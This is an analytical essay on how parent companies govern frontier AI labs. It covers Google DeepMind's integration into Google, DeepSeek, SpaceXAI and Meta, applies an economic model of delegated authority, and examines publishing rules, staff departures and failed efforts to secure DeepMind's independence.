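Alphabet also books the cost of developing its general AI models at group level instead of charging it to Search or Cloud. The head of Search therefore has no Gemini development bill to object to, and DeepMind doesn't have to persuade another division to fund each research project. DeepMind depended on its parent even more directly in its earlier years, when it ran up large losses. In 2019 the parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

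This arrangement makes DeepMind dependent on a single funder. If Alphabet's leaders decided to give Cloud customers another tenth of the chips, the lab would have no income of its own with which to outbid them. DeepMind has some protection because Search and Cloud now depend on Gemini, but that protects work on the next Gemini much more than research that no product needs yet.

When the Chinese lab DeepSeek began, it faced far less competition for its parent's money and computing power. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses AI to trade shares. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips. It had no cloud customers or search engine to supply, and its trading needed only part of its computing power. In 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer that the lab's problem was American limits on chip exports and had never been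 money.

DeepSeek still produced models that competed with those of much richer companies, so a parent in an unrelated business doesn't have to be a distraction. Having a hedge fund as a parent may even help, because the fund has no deadline for shipping an AI product. But the money came from trading profits, which can disappear in a bad year, and it went to AGI research because Liang wanted it to.

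## Reporting lines and the choice of research

At DeepSeek the same man controls the money and runs the lab, but in most large companies the executives with the right to choose a lab's research know far less about it than the researchers do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A chief executive who can't judge a technical proposal will usually approve it for fear of picking something worse, so the people who wrote it have real authority even though the executive has formal authority.

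### Why a well-informed parent gets fewer ideas

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a parent and its lab face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The parent has probability E of learning what each project would yield, and the lab has probability e. An informed parent picks its favourite. If only the lab is informed, it proposes its favourite and the parent accepts. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead, because some would do real damage.

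Suppose the lab's favourite project is worth 1 to the lab, and investigating costs it e²/2, so each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. The lab's findings matter only if the parent is uninformed, which has probability 1 − E. The lab also gains something when the parent chooses, but the lab's effort doesn't change that amount, so we can leave it out. What remains is:

(1 − E) × e − e²/2

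More effort raises the benefit at a rate of 1 − E and the cost at a rate of e, so the lab does best when the two rates are equal, at e = 1 − E.

- If E = 0.2, the lab chooses e = 0.8, and its favourite goes ahead with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.
- If E = 0.7, the lab chooses e = 0.3, and its favourite goes ahead with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

The parent's extra interventions explain only part of that fall. If the lab had kept its effort at 0.8, its favourite project would still have gone ahead 24% of the time. The rest of the fall, from 24% to 9%, happens because researchers who expect the parent to overrule them put less work into finding good projects.

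Now suppose the parent gives the lab the right to choose and can't take it back. An informed lab picks its favourite. A lab that has found nothing takes the parent's suggestion, if there is one. If the parent's favourite is worth half as much to the lab as its own, the lab does best by setting e = 1 − 0.5E.

| | E = 0.2 | E = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's effort if the parent decides | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the lab's favourite goes ahead | 64% | 9% |
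| Lab's effort if the lab decides | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Chance that the lab's favourite goes ahead | 90% | 65% |

These figures hold E fixed. In the full model, a parent that has given up the right to choose also investigates less, which raises the lab's effort a little further.

Whether the parent gains from delegating depends on how much it values the lab's favourite. Suppose the parent's own favourite is worth 1 to it, and E is 0.2. If the lab's favourite is worth 0.9 to the parent, the parent can expect 0.83 by delegating and 0.78 by keeping control, before the cost of its own investigations. If the lab's favourite is worth only 0.5 to the parent, delegating yields 0.47 and keeping control yields 0.52, so the parent does better to keep control. A lab is therefore most likely to get freedom when its choices already suit the parent. The parent has the least reason to grant that freedom when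 the lab's mission and the parent's profits diverge, which is when the lab most needs it.

The model also implies a safety problem, because researchers who expect headquarters to cancel a promising project, or to rush out a product, have a reason to tell headquarters less about it. A lab that its parent can overrule gains from sharing what it knows only if the parent's favourite is worth more to the lab than e, the lab's effort. In the example, the parent's favourite is worth 0.5 to the lab, so the lab with an effort of 0.8 does better to keep quiet.

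The model omits two things that matter a lot for AI. It leaves out budgets, so a lab could have every right to choose its research but no chips to carry it out. It also leaves out effects on the public, although more initiative could mean more careful projects or more reckless ones. In the model, the right to choose is also irrevocable, whereas the parent of a wholly owned lab can usually take it back. Aghion and Tirole suggest that reputation can substitute for an irrevocable right, because a boss with many subordinates may want to be known for intervening only in important matters. Such a reputation protects a lab only while its work is unimportant to the parent.

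The basic version of the model also assumes that staff don't respond to money. Adding bonuses tied to profit gives staff more real authority, because the boss has less need to check their proposals. But staff with large enough bonuses use that authority to propose whatever the boss would have chosen.

### How DeepMind moved closer to Google

For its first nine years under Google, DeepMind had a good deal of real authority. Google paid around $650 million for it in 2014, and Hassabis went on running it from London, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). Some people who worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective. His allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. Google could have overruled him at any time. DeepMind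 tried to make its informal freedom a formal right through long talks about a more independent structure, but the talks failed in 2021.

Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting the lab's scientists do blue-sky research without worrying so much about revenue. It may also have helped that executives who ran a search engine were poorly placed to judge a project on protein folding, and that the result made little difference to advertising sales.

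That changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google declared a "code red" over the threat to search (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). AI research now mattered a great deal to the parent, and Aghion and Tirole argue that a parent is less likely to delegate decisions that matter to it. They mention General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. Frontier AI is a more extreme case because its performance is hard to measure and it also threatens the mature business.

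In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in the announcement, *Google DeepMind*, that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, whose research was to contribute to Google's next products. His message to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), still referred to "AI - and ultimately AGI".

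Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist and reported to Pichai rather than to Hassabis. He was to lead the most important technical projects, starting with the models that became Gemini. This gave Pichai a second expert inside the lab who could tell him whether Hassabis's plans made sense. In the model's terms, this probably raised E.

Google also planned a scientific board to oversee the unit's research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). Another division, Google Research, kept subjects such as algorithms, quantum computing and climate, so the merger did not bring all of the company's long-term research into the new unit.

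In October 2024 the product team behind the Gemini app also joined Google DeepMind. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to improve feedback, speed up the release of new models in the app and make post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, more efficient. The move formally gave Hassabis more authority, since he now ran a consumer product as well as a lab. But it also gave executives at headquarters a simple way to judge him, by the app's number of users. The app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. Any executive can follow that figure without understanding the research, but it is a very poor measure of progress towards AGI.

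### What the merged lab worked on

The merger seems to have helped the lab pursue more capable AI at first. In April 2026 Hassabis said on a podcast that the lab had caught up with its rivals largely by "assembling together all the ingredients we already had", including computing power, according to 1001rss' *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup*. He was judging his own work, but the results support his account. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Two labs splitting Google's chips would have had more trouble building such a model.

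Commercial pressure also arguably moved DeepMind's research closer to AGI. Before 2023, its best-known systems each did one kind of thing, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes. Gemini handles a wide range of intellectual work, which is closer to what AGI means. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a quite different method would see this change as a detour.

Coding is the clearest example of a parent's interests hurting the capability aim. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because the company had not given coding enough priority. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Rivals were then working on agents that could write software, which later became the basis for other products. Google has acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding. The explanation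 for the lapse comes from one anonymous engineer, but it is plausible, because a company without a search engine would have had no search traffic to protect.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other work within a year. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), some moved to Gemini and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and drug discovery, several of which are long-term scientific problems. AlphaFold2 had also achieved its team's goal, so some of the researchers would have moved on under any owner.

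A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This fairly describes how their jobs changed, but it doesn't show that the lab gave up on AGI, since most developers now pursue AGI by building and selling very capable general models.

### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers faced a six-month embargo.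 The embargo covered strategically sensitive work on generative AI.

All the coverage goes back to that one newspaper report, so the number of articles doesn't make it more reliable. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies, which confirms a change but not the details.

For many scientists, publishing is a large part of what makes a project worth doing. In the model, if a ban on publishing cuts the value of the lab's favourite project from 1 to 0.7, the lab's effort falls in proportion. With E = 0.2, effort drops from 0.8 to 0.56, even though headquarters interferes no more than before.

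One researcher told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to picture the lab releasing the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. From a shareholder's point of view, the old policy of publishing such research was very generous to competitors.

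Keeping such methods secret probably helps Google's capability aim, at least for a while, but the effect on its public-benefit aim is less clear. Outside scientists lose useful knowledge, and the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup that benefits from free research, warned that the rules would stifle innovation. But people who worry about a race to build dangerous systems may be glad if powerful methods spread more slowly.

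Keeping a model's flaws secret is much harder to defend. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A short delay makes sense if a paper describes a security hole that a developer still has to fix. Otherwise, users are better off knowing about a model's weaknesses, and silence benefits only the company that sells the model. If the researchers' account is right, the rules put the parent's commercial interest ahead of the lab's public-benefit aim.

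### The change of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took the new post of chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody now holds the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

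Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements. In the memos he and Pichai published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis put his full attention on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture because he felt AGI was close at hand.

A sceptic would point to the timing, since Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab on an index kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, whose chief executive spoke to Nolan. Flash models are Google's smaller ones, so the comparison somewhat favoured its rivals, but Google had no larger new model to offer. One DeepMind engineer said that Google usually responds to underperformance with a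 huge reorganisation.

The two explanations overlap more than they conflict, because both Hassabis's memo and the anonymous accounts indicate that others were already running Gemini. Hassabis told staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". An engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Another said they had never seen him walk around the office's Gemini area, whereas Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, was "incredibly hands-on". Google answered that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. The explanations differ on how willingly he gave up running Gemini, which outsiders can't determine.

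The August change matters more for who might resist Pichai than for his formal authority, since he could already overrule Hassabis. Hassabis co-founded the lab, has a Nobel Prize and is famous enough that his resignation in protest would embarrass Google. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years and knows its research well, but he also serves as Google's chief AI architect and works at its California headquarters. Senior leaders of Google's cloud business cheered his appointment, and a source told Reuters to expect a more product-oriented Gemini.

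Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence to headquarters. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google can change its mind, since that statement is not a contract. Some autonomy is likely anyway, because Pichai also has to run Search, YouTube, Cloud and everything else Alphabet owns. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates have more real authority when their boss is overloaded or when a decision is too urgent to investigate, and both conditions apply at Google.

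### What followed

In September Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, eight weeks after the change, and made it generally available on October 13. In the announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work in large companies and defence against cyberattacks. By December, Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models, so the lab had not dropped out of frontier development.

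The new reporting line explains little of this. *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that Google was already describing work on its next generation as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" in July. Hassabis also praised Gemini 4's progress in the same memo in which he stepped aside. A model released ten weeks after a reorganisation mostly reflects decisions made before it, though the new managers may have sped up the last stages or set a firmer deadline. The first large model whose research Kavukcuoglu has directed from the start will be a better test of the new reporting line's effect.

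Google's list of uses for Gemini 4 is commercial, which fits the prediction of a more product-oriented model. But an emphasis on coding also serves the aim of building more capable AI, because AI that writes good software can help researchers build better AI. In coding, Google's customers and an AGI lab want similar things. Some other research, such as a new learning method that might take five years to work, has no customers. Google's record since August is too short to judge how that research has fared.

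### SpaceXAI and Meta

Musk, the parent's chief executive, directs the lab at SpaceXAI himself, with no separate lab head to mediate between him and the researchers. He can change what Grok trains on or move chips to it without persuading anyone. This helps if he is right and time is short, but if he is wrong, nobody below him has enough standing to stop him. On matters he follows closely, E is near 1, so the model predicts little initiative from researchers.

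But Musk also runs a rocket company and Tesla, so he can't follow everything closely. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss with several subordinates may give all their attention to some and none to the others, and that those who get the attention then show little initiative. Researchers on Musk's favourite project might therefore have less real freedom than those on a project he rarely asks about, though the second group could have trouble getting chips.

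Meta built its lab instead of buying one, but it too reorganised its research around a single effort. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded its research group, FAIR, in 2013, and the group published freely on subjects far from Meta's products. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, put its AI work into a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the unit, including at FAIR, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company.

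LeCun's disagreement was partly about science. He thinks that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence and that AI needs to learn how the physical world works. Meta gave its lab a more ambitious name while narrowing the range of methods it was prepared to back heavily. That was sensible if large language models are the right route, and their rapid progress since then supports the choice. Meta's place above Google on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 is also some evidence that the reorganisation did not ruin its effort to build more capable AI, though Meta also spent enormous sums on chips and new staff.

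### What integration did to the two aims

At Google DeepMind, integration has probably helped the lab build more capable AI overall. The merged lab had more computing power than DeepMind alone, concentrated on general models, and twice recovered after falling behind. But the lab had already merged when it fell behind the second time, and Google's worries about search and chat seem to have drawn attention away from coding.

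The drawback is a narrower range of research, and some research has moved outside the company. Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, will look for breakthroughs in machine learning and science, with Alphabet as an investor. Seru found that conglomerates also tend to move research outside the firm. If the next big idea comes from Discovery Loop, Alphabet may profit from it, but Google DeepMind won't necessarily be the lab that uses it to build AGI.

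The public-benefit aim has done worse because it depends on decisions over which researchers have less real authority. They have that authority when a decision requires knowledge that executives lack, such as how to train a model. Executives don't need that knowledge to decide whether to publish a paper about Gemini's flaws or whom to sell Gemini to. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, but Google didn't need their expertise to sign the contract.

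A large parent can also be more careful than a lab would be alone, because it has more to lose from a scandal. This may well have happened inside Google without outsiders hearing of it. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is not evidence of extra caution, however, because the reported reasons concern the model's coding ability.

Hassabis now has the clearest brief at Google for the public-benefit aim. He will work on research and strategy on AGI's effects on society, and an Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he will have few direct reports. He can advise Pichai and Kavukcuoglu, and his reputation may persuade them. But if he thinks a model needs another two months of testing, he will have to convince Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini and answers to Pichai.

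## Who leaves after a merger or reorganisation

If Kavukcuoglu turns down a request for two more months of testing, the researchers who wanted the extra time have no vote on the decision. They can resign, which is close to the only penalty that staff can impose on a parent company. That penalty can be serious because, although the parent owns the lab's chips, code and patents, much of the lab's knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why, is in people's heads.

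Staff can impose this penalty only once, though, because a researcher who threatens to leave over safety testing has some influence but loses almost all of it by leaving. The people who stay are likely to object less to the parent's plans, so a wave of resignations over a lab's mission may make it easier for the parent to change the mission again.

### When a start-up's staff get a new owner

Most employees of a start-up have no say in who buys it, whereas ordinary recruits choose their employer. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US census records to test whether this makes acquired employees more likely to leave. He followed 230,000 employees of high-tech start-ups that were bought between 1990 and 2011, in 3,700 deals. He compared them with ordinary recruits of the same gender and of similar age and pay who had joined the same buyer in the same year. Both groups were new to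 the buyer, so length of service can't explain the difference in departures.

In the first year after the purchase, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. (An earlier draft had 33%, the figure Somers gives in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*.) So about 22 of every 100 acquired workers left who would probably have stayed if they had chosen the job. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely than ordinary hires to have left.

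Kim also tested whether lack of choice was the reason. For each company, he calculated the share of past leavers who had gone to start-ups, as a rough measure of how much its staff liked working at start-ups. Acquired workers left more often if this share was higher at their old company than at the buyer. Ordinary hires who had made the same kind of move did not, presumably because they knew what to expect.

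The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. Kim suspects that they were waiting for their shares to vest, which is when the shares become theirs to keep. A parent company that counts departures at six months could therefore underestimate how many of its most valuable people will leave.

The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim reduced the problem by leaving out anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters. He also found that start-ups with patents lost about as many people as those without, which is some evidence against the idea that buyers take the technology and dismiss the staff. His main results exclude founders, though he reports that including them changes little.

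In the published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found a smaller gap where the founders stayed and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. DeepMind stayed a separate unit for its first nine years under Google, and two of its three founders stayed throughout. SpaceXAI soon stopped being a separate unit, and every founder except Musk left.

*Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) found that acquisitions substantially raise the rate at which acquired staff start companies. Kim suggests that a new owner may not prioritise their ideas. If an AGI lab drops a research direction after a takeover, former staff can therefore continue it at a new company.

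### Integrate the lab or leave it alone

The buyer of a start-up usually wants to combine the new technology with its own, which is harder if the start-up stays separate. Zollo, Puranam and Singh (2006), in *Organizing for innovation*, called this a dilemma between coordination and autonomy. They found that integration made new products less likely at acquired companies that had not launched one before the purchase, and at every acquired company straight after the purchase. Both effects disappeared as the acquired company's line of innovation matured.

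The Farrell Center's *Maximizing the benefit from technology-based acquisitions*, a summary for managers, concludes that a buyer should wait until the most exploratory work is over and then integrate quickly rather than gradually.

Google largely followed that advice with DeepMind. It left the lab mostly alone while its work was exploratory, then merged it with Google Brain in 2023, when the company urgently needed a product. SpaceX also moved quickly, but at a worse time. Six weeks after the merger, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. That put the lab back in the exploratory stage, when integration is riskier, even though Grok was already on the market.

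*Integrating Acquired Capabilities*, a later paper from the same research group, links a buyer's need to integrate to how much the two companies' work depends on each other. By that test, Google had a strong reason to merge two labs that were building similar models with the same chips. SpaceX had much less reason to integrate a chatbot developer, though that could change if it puts data centres in orbit.

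Both studies concern small technology companies, and the 2006 one counts product launches. A lab could launch many products and still lose the people who wanted to build AGI, or to build it carefully.

### The eleven who founded xAI with Musk

All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The table combines this account with those of Nolan, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no role, or no reason or destination.

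| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Reason or destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | – | February 2025 | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | – | January 2026 | Health |
| *SpaceX buys xAI* | | *February 2, 2026* | |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning team | February 2026 | – |
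| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | February 2026 | Reported tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 | – |
| Zihang Dai | – | By mid-March 2026 | – |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | March 2026 | – |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining | March 2026 | – |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's operations aide | March 2026 | – |

Four founders left in the two and a half years before the merger and seven in the eight weeks after it. The change is too sharp to call ordinary turnover. But Kim's explanation that people leave an owner they didn't choose doesn't fit well, because all eleven had chosen to work for Musk, who was still in charge.

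Few of those who left publicly explained why. Curry (2026) reported in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* that Wu and Ba both spoke warmly of xAI as they left. That is weak evidence of goodwill, since they may still own a lot of the company's stock, which would give them a good reason to be polite.

Musk described the exits as part of a planned reorganisation and told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. This suggests he wanted at least some of the founders to go. He had also said publicly that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so the people who built them had reason to expect trouble under any owner.

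Money may have influenced when people left. The merger's cash offer for staff shares gave founders who already wanted to leave a convenient time to do it. SpaceX's stock market listing came in June, too late to have prompted them, but it could have affected those who stayed longer. The listing made more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), though most of them probably came from the rocket business. It also gave the remaining xAI engineers a public market for their shares. An engineer who can sell several million dollars of stock has less to lose by resigning, whether over burnout or the lab's mission.

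The merger therefore seems to have influenced when the founders left more than why they left. Still, the lab lost the heads of its reasoning, pretraining and safety work within two months, just as it gained access to far more money.

### The wider staff, and the people SpaceX dismissed

More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok also left after the purchase, The Information reported. That count includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, so it can't be used to measure protest. It also doesn't show what share of the team left. Fifty departures would be a third of the team if 150 people worked on Grok in February, but 10% if 500 did, which is below Kim's first-year figure even for ordinary hires.

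PulseAugur's *SpaceXAI loses over 50 staff post-merger amid culture concerns* repeats TechCrunch's list of possible causes for the departures: burnout, new leadership, poaching by rivals, and share sales that weakened the incentive to stay. Nobody outside the company has worked out how much each contributed.

Later in the year SpaceX laid off around 60 people, most of the team working on its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They did not leave because they rejected the parent's plans. If the money and chips go to more general models, the cut might even help the aim of building more capable AI.

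One dismissal bears directly on the public-benefit aim. In June a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). But 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) dates his departure to September 2025, about five months before SpaceX bought the lab. If his account is right, xAI punished an employee for raising safety concerns before it had a parent company.

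### Google's losses in 2026

Google lost two of its best-known AI researchers within 48 hours in June 2026. One of them, Gemini co-leader Noam Shazeer, went to OpenAI. He called the decision difficult and praised his colleagues but gave no reason for leaving (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began.

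Shazeer had left Google once before, in 2021, unhappy with its caution about releasing a chatbot. In 2024 Google brought him back through a $2.7 billion deal to license his start-up's technology, and he stayed for about two years. His second departure illustrates Kim's remark that people "cannot be purchased and owned outright".

虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026) attributes Shazeer's second departure to the same slow approvals as his first, and describes reviews by several departments that took months. This is a commentator's inference, though a plausible one. Shazeer now leads research on model architecture at OpenAI, and he may simply have wanted to do that work.

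John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold team, announced his move to Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind. He gave no reason. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 听雨 (2026) in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, he had been a core member of Google's AI coding effort. Staff and executives worried that Google had no clear plan for selling coding tools to businesses, where Anthropic led. Anthropic was also spending heavily on AI for the life sciences, his original field. He could have left because Google lacked a clear plan, because he wanted to follow his scientific interests, or both.

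Jeff Dean left Google in August after 27 years, on the day Hassabis stepped aside. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined his new company, Discovery Loop. Of the three prominent leavers, only Dean publicly connected his departure with ownership, when he spoke of the freedom to make decisions outside a public company. He appears to have left without anger. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Pichai said Dean and Ghemawat left on good terms.

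None of the three came to Google through its purchase of DeepMind. Shazeer and Dean were long-standing Google employees, and Jumper joined DeepMind in 2017, more than three years after the sale. So their exits aren't evidence that DeepMind's original staff rejected their owner. Kim's reasoning may still apply to an internal reorganisation, although he didn't test that, because someone who joined a research lab and later ended up in a product division had no more choice about it than the staff of an acquired start-up.

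### Departures from labs without a parent

Founders also leave labs that no larger company owns. By August 2024, nearly nine years after OpenAI was founded, only three of its eleven founders were still there. xAI lost all of Musk's co-founders in less than three years. Anthropic still had all seven of its founders at the start of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are both independent, so independence alone can't explain whether founders stay.

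People can leave an AI lab over its direction even when no larger company owns it. Anthropic's founders all left OpenAI to start their own lab. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to products, and then joined Anthropic. Many people would have blamed Google if he had made the same complaint on leaving its AI lab.

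Every lab has to compete with rivals' pay. The Next Web mentions reports that Meta offered up to $300 million over four years to keep top researchers. A rich parent can help a lab match such offers. Thinking Machines, an independent lab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost senior staff to OpenAI in January 2026. Fortune (2026) explained that young labs can offer founding teams stock that may one day be worth billions, but can't give many employees as much cash as Google, Meta or OpenAI can. Young labs' stock options may also look riskier.

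Money didn't decide every move, however. Thinking Machines was among the labs that later hired people from SpaceXAI, even though SpaceXAI's parent company could easily have offered them more.

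## Attempts to bind a parent company to a lab's mission

A contract can restrain a parent company long after the people who negotiated it have left, whereas researchers lose their influence over the company when they resign. DeepMind's founders spent about seven years trying to limit what Google could do with their work. They got promises from Google, though apparently none that an outsider could enforce. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker Unilever bought in 2000, got much stronger terms in writing, but its independent directors have lost most of their case in court.

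### What Google promised in 2014

Founders have the most bargaining power just before they sign, while the buyer still needs their agreement. Even then, DeepMind was not in a strong position, because it needed money. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes funding constraints that gradually became uncomfortable. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he also disliked spending time and effort on fundraising.

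The founders still won concessions besides the price. Google agreed to an ethics board to oversee the lab's technology. According to *Time* magazine in 2024, Google also promised that the technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, described a more ambitious document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. An anonymous source told him that the agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI the lab might build.

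This apparently large concession would have taken effect only once the lab had AGI. Someone would have had to decide when that happened, and definitions of AGI differ so much that Google could have disputed the decision for years. Until then, the agreement as Hodson described it left Google free to use whatever else the lab made.

Neither company has published the sale contract, so it is unclear who could have enforced these commitments. DeepMind was poorly placed to do so because Google controlled it from the day of the sale. The founders may have had rights of their own, but to enforce them they would have had to sue their employer. Courts also usually award damages for the claimant's own loss, and a founder loses no money when an army uses a model. To stop the use, a founder would have had to find out about it and then get a court order. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the ethics board,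 so outsiders could not ask its members whether Google was keeping its word.

### The meeting at SpaceX

In 2015 Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted a meeting at SpaceX for the people who were going to oversee the lab. Later that year he co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. There is no public sign that the overseers ever blocked or changed a project.

The overseers could advise Google, but as far as outsiders know, they had no veto and no right to go to court. Google could stop inviting them, and Musk had given it a good reason to by helping to start a competitor. Whatever his motives, that would make a company hesitate to show its overseers its plans.

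Independent experts are still hard to find for a board overseeing a lab. Most people who understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it work for a developer, invest in one or might found one. A board member without those ties may have to rely on the lab's staff, who work for the parent, to explain the research.

### Project Mario

Mallaby's biography describes a later plan, code-named Project Mario, to make DeepMind more independent. The lab would have had a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

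Five votes make a majority on such a board. If each company's members vote together, either side needs two of the three independents to win, so control depends on who appoints them. If Alphabet could choose and replace two, it would have a reliable five-to-four majority, and DeepMind would be about as independent as an ordinary subsidiary. If the independents chose their own successors, Alphabet could lose a vote over technology on which it had spent billions, which any parent would find hard to accept.

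Alphabet could also have respected every decision of the board and still cut the lab's budget, unless it had signed a long-term funding agreement. Project Mario remained a proposal, so none of its terms could be enforced.

### The end of the talks

DeepMind's managers also proposed a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Singh (2021) describes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* They thought a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were working on, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

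British nonprofits often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. That form would have protected a mission clause in DeepMind's constitution only if Google wasn't the sole member, and the lab would still have needed money.

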